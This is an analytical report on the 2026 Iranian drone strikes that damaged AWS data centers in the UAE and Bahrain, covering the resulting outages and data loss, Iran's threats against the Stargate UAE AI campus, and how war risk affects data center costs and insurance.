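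Amazon took about 35 hours to mention drones. When 404 Media asked about the outage, the company neither confirmed nor denied an Iranian attack and pointed to its status page. At 00:19 UTC on March 3, AWS wrote that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. The first attacks therefore damaged three facilities, two of which took direct hits. heise online's *After drone attack* mentions only two data centers because it is about the UAE region. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, attributed the damage in Bahrain to "a drone hit", which is less precise than AWS's wording. According to Tom's Hardware, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

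AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting. The only detailed account of the damage inside a building is third-hand. Developments Today's *A regional cloud outage turns into a long reconstruction job* relays an Ars Technica article about an internal document that listed 14 server racks offline, five more affected, and flooding at one data center. Nineteen racks is a small number for a large data center, so if the count is right, the explosion itself destroyed little of the computing equipment, and the fire, water and loss of power did more to shut down the zone.

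### Why the second loss mattered more than the first

An availability zone is supposed to keep a failure from spreading beyond it. On March 1 and 2, this design worked and then failed in the same region within a day.

When the first UAE zone lost power, AWS redirected requests to the other two. Customers who already ran copies of their software in more than one zone could keep operating. Those who had put everything in the damaged zone had to start replacement servers elsewhere and load their latest backups. Demand for replacements made some types of server harder to get, and for several hours a fault in the network controls prevented customers from moving their internet addresses to the new machines. AWS had fixed most of these problems by about 02:00 UTC on March 2. Confluent recovered sooner, reporting in *Elevated Error Rates in AWS me-central-1 region* (2026) that all its services in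 the region were healthy at 21:41 UTC on March 1, about nine hours after the trouble began.

The loss of a second zone disabled services across the whole region. Customers could no longer start new servers, even in the undamaged zone. Two storage services, S3 for files and DynamoDB for databases, began to fail at high rates. AWS said S3 can withstand "the total loss of a single Availability Zone" and had continued to work normally after the first zone went down. Such storage systems generally spread copies or coded pieces of each file over several zones so they can rebuild it if one zone is lost. With two of three zones gone, too few pieces may be left.

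Many other AWS services store their own data in S3 and DynamoDB, so they also failed, even where their servers were intact. One was the management console, the web page customers use to control their systems. Customers needed the console and similar tools to copy their data out, so its failure made the outage harder to escape. Programs already running in the third zone mostly continued, but they could lose access to services that depended on the other two zones.

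Amazon's Bahrain region, like its UAE region, withstood the loss of one zone but failed when it lost a second. Bahrain lost its first zone on the same morning that the UAE lost its second, and it coped much as the UAE had on the first day. Confluent had its Bahrain services working by 10:35 UTC on March 2, while its UAE services were still down. Weeks later, Bahrain lost a second zone, and the entire region became unavailable.

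The weakness is the assumption that zones fail independently. Suppose accidents put each zone out of action one day in a thousand. If the accidents are unrelated, any given pair of zones will be down together about one day in a million, and a company can reasonably decide not to pay for protection against that. The calculation no longer works if the failures have a common cause. A fire in one building does not make a fire ten miles away more likely, but a war makes damage at both sites more likely, as does an enemy who knows both locations. Adding a fourth or fifth zone would mean an attacker needs more drones, but the zones' failures would still not be independent.

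Copies of data in another region helped only if that region was outside the war. Bahrain would have been a natural backup for a company in the UAE, but the strikes damaged both regions within a day. On March 2 AWS advised customers to recover their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

### Banks, delivery apps and backups

The outages quickly affected the public. Tom's Hardware reported problems at the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem, the payments firms Hubpay and Alaan, and three of the UAE's largest banks: Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank said its mobile app and digital platform were unavailable and blamed a regional IT disruption. The Stack noted that the bank did not name AWS, though a source had told Reuters that the outage was affecting financial institutions.

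Most of the consumer services came back within days. EnterpriseAM listed Careem, Alaan, Hubpay, the delivery app Talabat and the trading app Sarwa as working again soon after Amazon confirmed the drone strikes. EnterpriseAM's own website had also gone down, and its staff had to move it to another AWS region and restore missing data by hand. It is less clear how long the banks' services were down, because the reports that name the banks do not give recovery times.

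The March disruption was serious for people in the UAE and Bahrain, but the strikes had little effect outside the Gulf and did not threaten the cloud industry as a whole. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2026) contrasted them with earlier AWS software failures, which had taken down websites around the world. Unlike a fire in a building, a faulty update can spread through a global network.

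Some of the organizations that most needed to move their systems out of the region could not legally do so. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, describes customers under data residency rules, which require certain records to stay inside the country. These rules often cover government agencies, banks and healthcare providers. The affected customers could not restore their systems in Frankfurt or Singapore, so they had to wait. Governments adopt such rules partly to secure sensitive data against foreign access, but in March the rules kept some of that data in a war zone. AWS later reported that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, which suggests that the rules did not bind most of them or that regulators made exceptions.

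### Whether Iran aimed at Amazon

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS declined to comment, according to Tom's Hardware. There is little public evidence either that Iran deliberately targeted the site or that the US military used it.

The military claim has some basis. The Pentagon is a large AWS customer, and the US Navy's Fifth Fleet is headquartered in Bahrain. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs the company Zephr.xyz, told the trade publication DefenseScoop that workloads at Impact Levels 4 and 5 stay in the United States. Those levels cover sensitive unclassified information, although Tom's Hardware calls it classified. Secret data belongs at Level 6. Gorman also said that "contractor and non-operational data" at the damaged sites may have been affected. If he is right,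 a contractor's payroll or logistics files could have been in the Bahrain building, but systems used to direct American forces probably were not. No one has published evidence that the strike interrupted any military operation.

The strongest evidence for deliberate targeting comes from the UAE, although the IRGC's reported statement gave no reason for the strikes there. Drones directly hit two AWS buildings about seventeen hours apart. AWS places its zones far enough from each other that a single stray barrage would be unlikely to damage two of them. Two direct hits on one company's buildings would be a considerable coincidence if AWS was not the target.

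There are also reasons to think the data centers were hit by chance. Iran was launching large numbers of missiles and drones at both countries, and drones or falling debris also hit hotels, apartment buildings and a port. An attacker firing that many weapons at built-up areas will damage some buildings it did not target. In Bahrain, the one place where the IRGC said it had aimed at Amazon, the drone missed, which could mean poor aim or a different target nearby. Iran had an obvious reason to claim even unplanned damage afterward, because the claim would make an accidental hit look like a precise strike on American power.

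Iran probably targeted the UAE sites deliberately, and it may well have done the same with the Bahrain one. Its motive is much less certain. Iran could have wanted to disrupt military data, hurt an American company, or frighten the Gulf governments by shutting down their banks. The last aim fits the results best, but results are weak evidence of intent. For data center owners, whether the strikes were deliberate matters mainly for judging future risk. A data center would face roughly the same risk as a hotel of the same size if the damage was accidental, but a greater risk if it was deliberate, especially since Iran went on to threaten other American technology sites by name.

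### The second Bahrain zone

On March 23 a second zone in Bahrain began to fail. The networking company Alkira noticed problems there at 13:07 UTC and reported them early the next day in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), adding that its other Bahrain zone had been out of service since March 1. Amazon blamed drone activity in the area but did not say whether a drone had hit the facility, according to a Reuters story summarized by BTW Media.

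Users of the accounting program Manager lost work on 23 March 2026. In *Lost all transactions made on the 23.03.2026*, a thread on the program's forum, its operator explained that the Bahrain region was running "only in a very limited capacity" with no clear date for recovery, so he had moved every customer hosted there to Europe. The copy he had kept outside the region was about 20 hours old, and users had to re-enter everything they had added since. They still fared better than many, because he had kept a copy abroad.

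AWS gives a later date for the loss of the second zone, writing in September that the region became unavailable "following the disruption of a second Availability Zone in April". The zone may have been damaged in March and failed completely in April, or there may have been two attacks. The date of the March incident is well documented in customers' records, and Amazon linked the incident to drones, but a direct hit remains unproven. AWS is a strong source that the zone went down in April because of war damage, but it did not give a day or mention a particular strike. If there was a new attack that month, it most likely came before the ceasefire on April 8.

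The evidence for a further hit in July, when the fighting resumed, is weaker still. AWS did not report one in its public notices, which continue to September 15. A hit is still possible, because Bahrain was already offline and AWS was already telling customers to leave the UAE region, so new damage might not have caused a visible outage. The September notice suggests that the harm in the UAE had spread, since it counts all three zones there as affected, and AWS had said in March that the third was operating normally. Later damage could explain the change, but so could the third zone's dependence on the other two.

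### From "at least a day" to no recovery

On March 2 AWS expected repairs to take "at least a day". Its engineers worked on the software and the buildings at the same time, and the software recovered faster. By the afternoon of March 3, customers in the UAE could save new files to S3 and read them back, because AWS had altered the service to run on the remaining equipment. They could not read some older files until AWS had repaired the buildings where those files were stored.

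AWS then messaged affected customers directly and posted no public updates until April 30. That day it announced that the UAE region was "currently unable to reliably support customer applications" and that Bahrain was unavailable. It had suspended the relevant billing in both regions and expected recovery to take several months. On May 6 the database company MongoDB told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that there was no way to recover data held only in Bahrain. Two of the three UAE zones were still badly impaired, and MongoDB urged customers there to move instead of waiting.

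On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, AWS announced that some of the losses were permanent. It could not restore anything held only in the UAE zone that was hit first or only in the Bahrain region. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) both reported the announcement as a loss of customers' data. AWS did not publish how many customers lost data or how much.

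The Bahrain loss is more troubling than the UAE loss for anyone who relies on zones. Keeping everything in a single UAE zone went against standard advice, but a customer in Bahrain could have followed that advice, spread copies over several zones and still lost them all. AWS acknowledged this, writing that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". It had urged customers to copy their data out of Bahrain from March 2 onward, and by its account most did so before the region failed. They had at least three weeks between the first strike and the loss of the second zone, though a heavier first attack might have left them only hours.

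In September, AWS was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and said it was replacing the damaged equipment. It promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no date for either region's return. Its status page still listed both regions as disrupted on November 13. Some of the delay may be due to the war rather than the damage, since a company has little reason to rush new servers into a building that Iran could hit again. AWS has not said how much each contributed.

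### What was running in the damaged buildings

None of the damaged facilities resulted from the May 2025 agreements. AWS announced its Bahrain region in July 2019, according to BTW Media, and opened its UAE region in 2022. In both regions, it sold ordinary cloud services, mainly storage, databases and rented servers, to businesses and governments in the area.

Some AI work did run there. The disrupted services in both regions included Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to finished AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and run their own. A company in Dubai that relied on Bedrock for a chatbot could have lost the chatbot in March. But AWS offers both services as standard products in many regions, so their presence does not mean that a site holds many advanced chips. There is no public evidence of frontier compute in any of the damaged buildings. AWS and Humain planned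 to install their chips in Riyadh, and the UAE did not announce G42's first delivery until May.

The strikes tested directly whether Iran could reach a commercial data center in the Gulf and how long one takes to repair, but only indirectly what would happen to an AI campus. An AI data center depends on power, cooling and dry equipment at least as much as an ordinary one does, and the first UAE site went offline because firefighters had to cut the electricity. Having several availability zones would do little to protect a large training run, which cannot be split between them, but a developer with copies of the weights abroad would lose computing capacity and not the model. A government could also place air defenses around one large campus more easily than around dozens of commercial buildings across its cities. The strikes provide no evidence of how well such defenses would work, because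 there is no public record of what protection, if any, the AWS sites had.

The first attacks damaged only three of a reported 233 data centers in the region, or about 1 percent, but the damage was enough to disable most of one AWS region and begin the loss of another. Defenders of building in the Gulf can fairly cite the percentage against claims that Iran crippled Gulf computing. It is a poor measure of vulnerability, however, because no one knows how many of the 233 Iran tried to hit. It also leaves out the second Bahrain zone and counts a small server room the same as a building that supports a national bank.

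## Iran's threat to the Stargate UAE site

The Amazon buildings that Iran damaged in March held ordinary cloud services. On April 3, 2026, Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a site meant for frontier compute that makes up the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus. There is no public report that Iran hit it. But the critics of 2025 were concerned about this kind of site, so it matters how exposed the campus is and what its owners would lose in a successful attack.

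### From a list of offices to a video of the campus

Iran's threats against technology companies became more specific over about three weeks. On March 11 Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the IRGC, published a list headed "Iran's New Targets". According to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026), Tasnim said the range of legitimate targets would widen as the war did. The list named sites linked to Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026), citing CSIS, gives a total of 29 sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE.

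Many of the 29 listed sites were offices. In *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’*, Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the list included Palantir's main office in Tel Aviv, an Nvidia engineering center, and Amazon data centers in the UAE. Small Wars Journal takes the list as confirmation that Iran was deliberately attacking data infrastructure, but only part of the list fits that description. An attack on an office could kill people and frighten investors, but it would remove almost no computing power.

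The IRGC issued the next list in its own name on March 31. It threatened 18 companies, most of them American, and accused the listed American technology firms of helping to select and track people for assassination. The IRGC told employees to leave their workplaces, set a deadline of 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1, and threatened to retaliate against one of the companies' facilities for every further assassination in Iran. The list included four of the Stargate UAE partners (Cisco, G42, Nvidia and Oracle) but not OpenAI or SoftBank. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* reproduces all the names.

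The list was a poor guide to what Iran would hit next. Amazon was not on it either, yet on the day of the deadline the Financial Times reported that another strike had damaged the company's cloud operations in Bahrain, according to The Express Tribune's *Big Tech targets in Iran war* (2026). That date fits AWS's later statement that it lost its second Bahrain zone in April.

Iran then said it had attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai. The Dubai government's media office called this "fake news", but a day later it confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Iran had apparently exaggerated, and Dubai's initial denial was too broad, so both governments' statements on data centers call for caution.

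The video of April 3 came from Ebrahim Zolfaghari, spokesman for the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, the joint command of Iran's armed forces, though many outlets attributed it to the IRGC. Zolfaghari said that if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, as Trump had threatened to do, Iran would strike Israel's energy and communications infrastructure and "all similar companies within the region that have American shareholders". These targets would face "complete and utter annihilation", according to the translation in Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026). G42 would count as a company with American shareholders because Microsoft has invested in it.

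Zolfaghari does not mention Stargate in his published remarks. After he speaks, the video shows a map of apparently empty desert near Abu Dhabi, then the same area with the campus visible. The caption on screen is "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". Google may not have hidden the site, since construction began only in 2025 and an older satellite image would show bare sand. According to TNW (2026), the video was the first time Iran had singled out the facility.

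Iran repeated the threat in more general terms during the autumn. On October 11, Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) quoted Mohsen Rezaei, a former IRGC commander who heads the Supreme National Security Council, warning of attacks on "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if heavy fighting resumed. In an interview CNN published on November 30, he threatened the data centers that American companies were building in the region. He said "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (quoted in Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026) and predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century".

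The prediction is far-fetched. In a Gulf News analysis, *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Stephen (2026) noted that Rezaei gave no evidence for it and that the International Energy Agency expects the United States to have about half of the world's data center market by 2030. The chips that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in November 2025 were together worth roughly $2 billion. Losing them all would hurt their owners and might unsettle technology shares, but it would not cause a depression. The threat makes more sense as pressure. Sam Winter-Levy, the Carnegie fellow who had warned about drones in 2025, told the Anadolu news agency in April that Iran was trying to raise costs for the United States and the Gulf states until they ended their operations.

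### No recorded strike on the campus

Reuters examined the project in September 2026 and reported the April threat but no strike on the site (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and the first 200 megawatts were still due to come online before the end of the year.

On July 22 an Iranian army spokesman, Akbar Mirinia, announced that Iranian forces had destroyed a "huge data center" in the UAE during the war. The Egyptian newspaper Veto (فيتو) reported in *إيران* (2026) that he described a facility built over 20 years with American, European and Israeli investment. That description does not match Stargate UAE, which was about a year old at the time, and does not fit Amazon's UAE region well either, since it opened in 2022. The claim may be mostly propaganda.

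Iran's reasons for holding back are unclear. The ceasefire began five days after the video appeared, and a threat loses its value as leverage once the attacker carries it out. There was also probably little frontier compute to destroy in early April, since G42's first chips were not announced until May. A strike then would have endangered construction workers and damaged power equipment and unfinished halls, but a strike on the same buildings in 2027 could destroy chips worth billions of dollars. Iran's restraint in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what it would do later.

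### Beside Al Dhafra Air Base

Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site shown in the video is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The location had not been public. The base hosts American troops, and Iran targeted it during the war.

*Iran conflict 2026*, a report for the defense publisher Janes (Binnie, 2026), includes a May 2025 photograph of launchers for three of the UAE's air defense systems, Patriot, THAAD and M-SAM II, at the nearby base. Dennis Murphy, a Georgia Tech researcher quoted in Small Wars Journal, described commercial data centers as "large, relatively fragile" and without air defenses of their own. That probably fits Amazon's buildings better than a campus near the base. But the launchers are designed mainly to stop missiles and aircraft, not cheap drones, and a photograph taken nine months before the war does not show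 what was protecting the area in March.

The base is also a target, and drones that miss it, or debris from those shot down, can land on nearby sites. If interceptors ran short, commanders would presumably protect American troops and aircraft before data centers. On March 1, two drones hit the Al-Salam naval base in Abu Dhabi and set storage containers on fire, Janes reported, citing the UAE's defense ministry.

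The location also has a political drawback. Winter-Levy argued that Iran was refusing to distinguish between the civilian and military functions of American companies. Having the campus beside an American garrison makes that refusal easier to defend in public, whatever the computers are used for. The location probably makes the campus safer from a small attack, which the nearby defenses have a good chance of stopping, but less safe in a long war in which the base is a regular target.

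### How many drones get through

The UAE's defense ministry said that by March 10, in the first days of the war, it had detected 1,475 Iranian drones and intercepted 1,385 of them, or 93.9 percent, while the other 90 fell inside the country, according to Gulf News' *Six fatalities and 122 injuries reported as UAE intercepts missiles and drones*. Of the 262 ballistic missiles it detected, the ministry destroyed 241, while 19 fell into the sea and two landed in the UAE. It shot down all eight cruise missiles. Drones therefore made up 90 of the 92 weapons that landed in the UAE without being intercepted.

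Later totals do not give an interception rate. On March 11 the ministry said 1,514 drones had been "intercepted" since the start of the war, according to Emirates247's *UAE Air Defences Intercept Six Ballistic Missiles, Seven Cruise Missiles, 39 Uavs* (2026). But that figure equals the 1,475 drones detected by the previous day plus the 39 stopped on March 11, so it must include the 90 that got through. By May 10 the UAE had "engaged" 2,265 drones, 551 ballistic missiles and 29 cruise missiles, according to Emirates247's *UAE air defences intercept two UAVs* (2026). It was shooting down missiles and drones again in July.

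The ministry has an interest in reporting a high interception rate, and nobody has independently checked its figures. They are also an imperfect measure of damage, because a drone that fell inside the country may have crashed in empty desert, and burning debris from an intercepted drone may have hit a building.

Even a very good interception rate leaves a real chance of a hit when an attacker sends many drones. If defenders stop 95 percent of drones and 20 fly toward the same site, the chance of stopping all 20 is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore about 64 percent. Small changes in the rate matter a great deal, as the ministry's daily figures show.

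| Share of drones stopped | Basis for the rate | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 119 of 121 on March 7 | 28% |
| 95% | Round figure | 64% |
| 93.9% | 1,385 of 1,475 up to March 10 | 72% |
| 74.3% | 26 of 35 on March 10 alone | 99.7% |

The calculation assumes that all 20 drones would hit the campus if nobody stopped them. It also applies a national average to one place, which may be better or worse defended than the rest of the country. Most importantly, it assumes that one drone's fate has no bearing on the next's, which is unlikely. Drones that arrive together face the same radars, crews and stock of interceptors, so they tend to fail or succeed together. The interception rate was 98 percent on March 7, according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences intercept 15 ballistic missiles, 119 drones on Saturday* (2026), and 74 percent three days later, a gap too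 wide to be chance variation around a constant rate.

Dropping the assumption lowers the chance that any drone gets through but raises the chance that several do. If defenders stop every drone on half of all days and 90 percent on the other half, the average is still 95 percent. But the chance that at least one of 20 gets through falls from 64 percent to 44 percent, while the chance that three or more get through rises from about 8 percent to 16 percent.

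One hit would not necessarily disable a large campus. The planned site covers 10 square miles, and a single drone might burn part of one building or land in a parking lot. The damage depends on what it strikes. Winter-Levy pointed to the chillers and the power supply, whose loss could shut down a whole facility. But a campus with several separate power and cooling systems might lose one hall and keep the others running.

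### An AI campus compared with a cloud region

Amazon spreads a cloud region over separate zones, while a developer building an AI campus for training wants its chips close together because they need very fast links. At a full gigawatt, the campus would have $10 billion to $14 billion of chips on one site. That makes it a more valuable target than a cloud region's scattered buildings, but also makes expensive defenses easier to justify.

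Both kinds of site stop working without power and cooling. Atalan notes in *The Gulf’s AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, that Amazon's physical security is designed mainly to keep out intruders, not to withstand drones. An AI campus needs far more electricity in one place, and its densely packed chips overheat sooner if the cooling fails. Some of its power also comes from outside the site, and nuclear plants are to supply part of it. The Emirati government has already condemned what it called the terrorist targeting of the perimeter of Barakah, the country's nuclear plant (UAE Embassy, *UAE condemns terrorist targeting of Barakah Plant perimeter*). A similar attack might leave every chip intact but still stop the work until repairs were finished.

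Destroyed chips are harder to replace. Amazon was still replacing ordinary equipment in the UAE six months after the strikes. G42 would need to obtain thousands of Nvidia's most advanced chips while other customers were waiting for theirs, then ship them into a country under attack. Its first batch took almost a year to arrive, although licensing caused much of that delay.

An attack that stopped a training run would destroy little of the work, because developers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to continue. They would lose only the work done since the last checkpoint. With 100,000 chips and an hourly checkpoint, that is at most 100,000 chip-hours, or about $500,000 at an assumed price of $5 an hour. The chips themselves would cost nearly $3 billion. To be able to resume, developers need a copy of the checkpoint outside the campus,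 and preferably outside the Gulf. Even then, a developer with no other large cluster free could have to wait months to continue the run.

If a data center stops serving users, the developer can send their requests to sites in other countries, with some delay, and divide them among many sites, but it needs spare capacity there. Replacing a gigawatt of inference would take several hundred thousand GB300-class chips, and few companies keep so many idle. Atalan reports that within a couple of weeks of the strikes, Gulf clients and others asked about up to 500 megawatts of data center capacity in India. These were only inquiries, and even 500 megawatts would be half of Stargate UAE's first phase.

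Who suffers from an outage depends on what the campus is used for. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt could give all of the UAE's public bodies and businesses access to the most advanced AI models, according to The Straits Times. If they come to rely on it, an attack could disrupt their work across the country, much as the Amazon strikes disrupted banks. Any rules that keep their data inside the UAE would make it harder to switch to data centers abroad. If an American developer used the campus mainly to train models, it would lose time and computing capacity, but its users in the United States might not notice.

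## What war risk adds to the cost of a Gulf data center

Iran can make a Gulf data center more expensive without hitting it, because war risk delays materials, raises insurance prices, and leads engineers to want extra pay to work there. The most detailed public estimate of these costs comes from Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on June 8. In July, two of them co-wrote a Just Security article that applied the paper's model to the UAE.

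Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy both argued in 2025 against building AI data centers in the Gulf. But their model ranks the prewar UAE first among ten countries, just ahead of the United States, so they do not seem to have chosen its assumptions to suit their argument. The model measures the return to a data center's owner and leaves out any harm to the United States from losing computing power in a crisis.

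### How the model values a site

The hypothetical site draws 100 megawatts and runs Nvidia GB200 chips. A hyperscaler builds it on empty land and pays for it from its own profits. The model subtracts the site's costs from its income over twelve years, then adds an estimate of what the business would be worth afterward. It discounts future amounts by about 6 percent a year after inflation, which values an American site at roughly $10 billion.

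Computing equipment makes up about 70 percent of the construction cost and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference. Electricity matters less than people often assume. At an assumed US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 megawatts running all year costs about $66 million, less than 5 percent of revenue.

The paper's revenue estimate assumes that a chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time. A full site then earns nearly $200 million a month, which implies about 39,000 chips. Rental prices fall as better chips appear, so monthly revenue could drop to tens of millions of dollars before the owner replaces the chips after four years.

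A one-year delay costs the American site $543 million, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled ($441 million) or if it went without typical state tax incentives ($338 million). Most of that loss seems to come from getting the money later, since delaying $10 billion by a year at a 6 percent discount rate lowers its present value by about $566 million. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a late building doesn't necessarily leave them idle.

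Delay is much more expensive if the chips have already arrived. If a full site's chips sit in a warehouse for six months, the owner could lose almost $1.2 billion in revenue from the period when the chips earn the most. Running them for six extra months at the end of their lives would recover only a fraction of that.

### Construction speed in the two countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use prewar construction times of 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States, measured from project approval to first operation. These times exclude early planning and the further year that a site needs to reach full power. The American figure is the average of 18 months, for sites that start on their own gas turbines, and 30 months, for sites that wait for a grid connection. It applies to places that welcome data centers, such as Texas. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, powered up its first phase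 in 13 months.

The UAE's advantage comes from a government that can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. But the estimate of 22 months relies heavily on projections for one unfinished project, Stargate UAE. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a cost comparison by an AI policy research group, reported only moderate-to-low confidence in its figures outside the United States and noted that nobody had yet built a data center of 100 megawatts or more in the UAE. Given this evidence, a two-month lead is too small to mean much.

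GovAI compared costs in the United States and the UAE, leaving out connection times, and found that the totals were similar. Construction was cheaper in the UAE, but GovAI estimated that energy was cheaper in the United States, contrary to the usual argument for building in the Gulf.

### What the war does to the result

The authors modeled a short war and a prolonged one. "Non-IT costs" are everything in construction except the computing equipment.

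| Scenario | Added construction time | Rise in non-IT costs | War insurance per year, as a share of construction cost | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Six more months would bring construction time in the UAE to 28 months, four months longer than in the United States. The short war lowers the value of a UAE site by 5.2 percentage points, or about $520 million.

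By a rough estimate, delay accounts for about 60 percent of the added cost. Suppose that 100 megawatts cost $3 billion to build, in line with the $30 billion often quoted for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. A six-month delay costs $353 million in the American version of the model, and the reported results for other countries are similar. A 10 percent rise in non-IT costs adds about $90 million. Insurance at 0.5 percent is $15 million a year, or about $125 million in present value over twelve years. The total is roughly $570 million, close to the model's result.

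The six-month delay is an assumption, and Stargate UAE may have avoided much of it. Informa Connect reported that G42 had bought all the equipment with long delivery times by October 2025, before the war. If the first 200 megawatts start up by the end of 2026, as G42 still planned in September, they will have taken about 19 months from the announcement. Later phases lack this advantage because their builders must order equipment and recruit engineers in a region that has been at war.

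Neither war scenario includes the cost of protecting buildings against drones, which could be considerable. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) put the cost of a new underground data center in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot.

### What insurers will cover

Ordinary commercial property policies exclude war, so owners have to buy separate cover from specialist insurers. The best evidence on its price comes from an early April interview with Joe Peiser, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, in *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). A policy paying up to $100 million for damage from war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by then. The rate rose from 0.25 percent of the insured amount to 5 percent, which is ten times the rate used in the model for a short war.

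Insuring a $30 billion project at 0.5 percent would cost $150 million a year. At the April rate of 5 percent, that premium would cover only $3 billion, a tenth of the project's value. Full cover for the 100-megawatt site at 5 percent would also cost $150 million a year, and two years of it would cost about $275 million in present value, nearly as much as the six-month delay. If the rate lasted for the life of the site, insurance would replace delay as the largest cost the war adds to it.

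No owner could have bought that much cover in April. Peiser said developers could insure a single property for up to $3 billion before the war, but now "the max we could probably do is $100 million." That is about 3 percent of the value of a $3 billion site and about 0.3 percent of a $30 billion one. He spoke a few days before the ceasefire, so both the price and the limit probably reflect the market near its worst.

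Very large data centers are hard to insure fully even in peacetime. An adviser at the broker Marsh told ENR, a construction magazine, "You can't really buy $20 billion insurance on a $20 billion project." *Data center values outstrip insurance capacity as AI build-out accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that up to half the value of a hyperscale campus may be uninsured. In July, the broker Willis said the world market could offer up to $15 billion in cover for a large data center, according to InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* (2026). That peacetime limit is 150 times the one Peiser gave for war cover in the Gulf.

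Insurers have reason to be cautious. Peiser estimated they had about $50 billion of war policies in force in the Middle East at the old, lower prices. Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*, a broker's market note, put losses from the region's tensions since February 2026 at about $2.1 billion and forecast more as claims for lost business came in. Peiser put insured losses from four years of war in Ukraine at about $750 million, although insurers had insured far less there.

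An owner without insurance still bears the expected loss. Suppose that each year there is a 5 percent chance of an attack that destroys a tenth of a $3 billion site. The average loss is $15 million a year, the same as the model's figure for insurance. If the attack also shut down the whole site for six months while its chips were new, the owner would lose up to another $1.2 billion in revenue, which averages up to $60 million a year. Six months is realistic, since Amazon's damaged sites were down for longer. The 0.5 percent assumption therefore looks low for an owner who expects regular fighting, though it may be enough for one who expects a lasting peace.

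A company as large as Amazon can absorb such losses. Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers* reports that Amazon gave customers about $150 million in credits after the March strikes and that insurance will not cover this cost. Lenders are less likely to accept an uninsured building as security for a loan. The model avoids this problem by assuming that the owner pays from its own profits, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Oracle, a partner in Stargate UAE, has financed its data centers mainly with debt.

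### Shipping and energy

Ship insurance also rose sharply, but it matters less to a data center. *Mideast Gulf ship insurance costs soar as US-Iran war escalates, say sources* (Saul and Jones, 2026) reported that premiums rose from about 0.2 percent of a ship's value to as much as 1 percent within 48 hours of the first strikes, which adds up to $800,000 for a ship worth $100 million. The rate for tankers peaked at around 2.5 percent for seven days and had eased to 1 percent by late March, according to *War risk insurance cost off highs but still elevated in Persian Gulf* (Mohindru, 2026). It was still about 1 percent on April 13, when Argus Media reported discounts of 35 to 50 percent for ships that made no claim.

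These costs are spread over a whole cargo, so they add little to the price of any one transformer or cooling unit. Late delivery is a bigger problem. The war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, and the research firm DC Byte told Semafor that trouble around the Strait of Hormuz could raise costs for the 2 gigawatts of data centers under development in the Gulf. Even if non-IT costs rose by 30 percent instead of 10, the 100-megawatt site would cost only about $180 million more.

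In March the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) announced a $20 billion program to help insure ships passing through Hormuz. The program does not cover buildings, such as a data center in Abu Dhabi. Morgan Lewis' *War Insurance in the Middle East* (2026) distinguishes it from the political risk insurance that DFC already sells, which can protect investments against political violence.

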